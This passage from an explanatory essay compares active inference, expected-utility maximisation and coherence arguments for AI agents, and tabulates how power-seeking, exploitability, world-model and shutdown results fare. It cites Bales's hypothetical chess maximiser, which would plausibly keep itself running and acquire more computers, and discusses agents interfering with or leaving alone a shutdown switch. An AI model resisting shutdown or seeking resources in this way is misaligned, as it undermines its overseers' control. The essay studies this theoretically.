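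Without the information term, the agent is an ordinary maximiser whose utility is the sum of log g(xₜ). With the term, it still behaves like this maximiser if all its policies would give it the same amount of information. Conversely, Levine notes that any bounded utility function on observations equals log g for some goal distribution, apart from a constant.

The information term can change which option an agent chooses. An expected utility maximiser seeks information only if it may help with a later choice or if its utility function rewards finding out. Suppose a creature with one choice left can sit by a fire or look at a lamp. The fire is certain to feel warm and provides no information. The lamp is red or green, depending on a hidden state, and the creature thinks the two colours are equally likely. Its goal distribution assigns probability 0.4 to warmth and 0.3 to each colour.

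| Choice | Surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sit by the fire | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| Look at the lamp, colour unknown | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| Look at the lamp, colour already known | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |

The creature looks at the lamp when it doesn't know the colour, although it has no further use for the information. If it knew the colour, whether red or green, it would sit by the fire instead. It therefore prefers warmth to red and warmth to green, but prefers an even chance of red or green to warmth. This violates independence, so no utility function over hidden states and observations can reproduce all three choices. If we use log g as the utility, looking at the lamp is also dominated, because the fire is better in both hidden states.

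A defender of utility functions can add the creature's beliefs to the function's domain and assign a value to learning the colour. Unlike Dewey's construction, this still yields predictions, because the formula fixes the value of information before anyone observes the creature's behaviour. Active inference is therefore close to maximising a utility function over observations, with an added value for information that such a function can't express.

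### How each theory fares

| Theory | No best option | Expected utility undefined | Incomplete preferences | Selection against individual maximisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking results | Still predict choices when the gain in power is large | Give no prediction | Hold for power that expands options in every direction, unless members' wishes cancel out | May mispredict single copies that randomise |
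| Exploitability forecast | Holds for near-optimal behaviour | Fails | Disputed | Fails for the individual |
| World-model theorems | Premise makes sense, but the proofs need extending | Premise has no meaning if regret is undefined | Goal-based theorem can still apply; causal theorem needs a utility function | Proofs don't cover randomising copies |
| Shutdown proposal | Near-optimal choice for each shutdown time may be enough | Fails if options with the same shutdown time have undefined values | Requires them to be stable | Depends on whether selection rewards resisting shutdown |

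### A special case or a good approximation

Some people conclude from such failures that maximisation is a special case, and that theorists should stop treating it as the natural form of an intelligent agent. DragonGod (2023) argues for this view in *Contra “Strong Coherence”*. A strongly coherent system has final goals that never change, and its decisions approximately maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. According to DragonGod, no animal is strongly coherent, and deep learning is unlikely to produce a system that is.

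The main evidence comes from evolution. Play, friendship and fear probably evolved because they helped mammals survive and reproduce, but mammals seem to value play and friendship for their own sake. Selection for one objective therefore produced many separate values, each of which influences decisions only in some contexts. Such an agent may avoid wasting resources without ever replacing its values with a single utility function. DragonGod calls the argument low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on which environments select for coherence, and how strongly.

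The constructions partly support this view. They show that the case for maximisation depends on conditions such as complete preferences, a best available policy and risks that copies don't all share. But a proof that an agent could lack a utility function doesn't show that trained AI systems will lack one.

A commenter on the post argues that agents will tend to remove the conflicts among their values that they care about most, but won't want to become maximisers in every context, because that would mean giving up some of what they now value. Another commenter replies that such agents could still build a maximiser, since anyone can put a mind inside a loop that proposes plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. DragonGod answers that we don't know how to design a sophisticated intelligent system directly and can only find one by a search process such as training, and that such processes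 don't produce maximisers.

The opposing lesson is that we can make most predictions about an agent if it approximately maximises fairly simple goals. Bales gives the example of a system that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Such a system plausibly has reason to stay in operation and acquire more computers. We can predict this without knowing whether it satisfies the continuity axiom or how it chooses between two equally good moves.

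But the prediction depends heavily on the goal. An ordinary chess program also chooses moves that maximise its estimated chance of winning, but it considers only legal moves in the current game and never tries to acquire a computer. Both systems are approximate maximisers, but only one is likely to seek power. This supports Bales's suggestion that the content and scope of an AI's goals may matter more than whether it fits one mathematical model exactly.

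Treating an agent as an approximate maximiser is also more useful for some questions than for others. If near-absolute power would greatly improve an agent's prospects, small departures from maximisation are unlikely to change its choice. But small departures can't explain Thornley's robot, which leaves the switch alone however many machines it could build by evening. An approximate maximiser will interfere once the gain is large enough.

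Researchers could test the two views by measuring how an AI system trades one thing for another in different contexts, such as how much accuracy it will give up to save a minute when it writes code and when it translates a letter. If the system has a single utility function over total errors and total time, its rate of exchange should be roughly the same in both tasks. If its values depend on context, the rates may differ, and further training need not bring them together.
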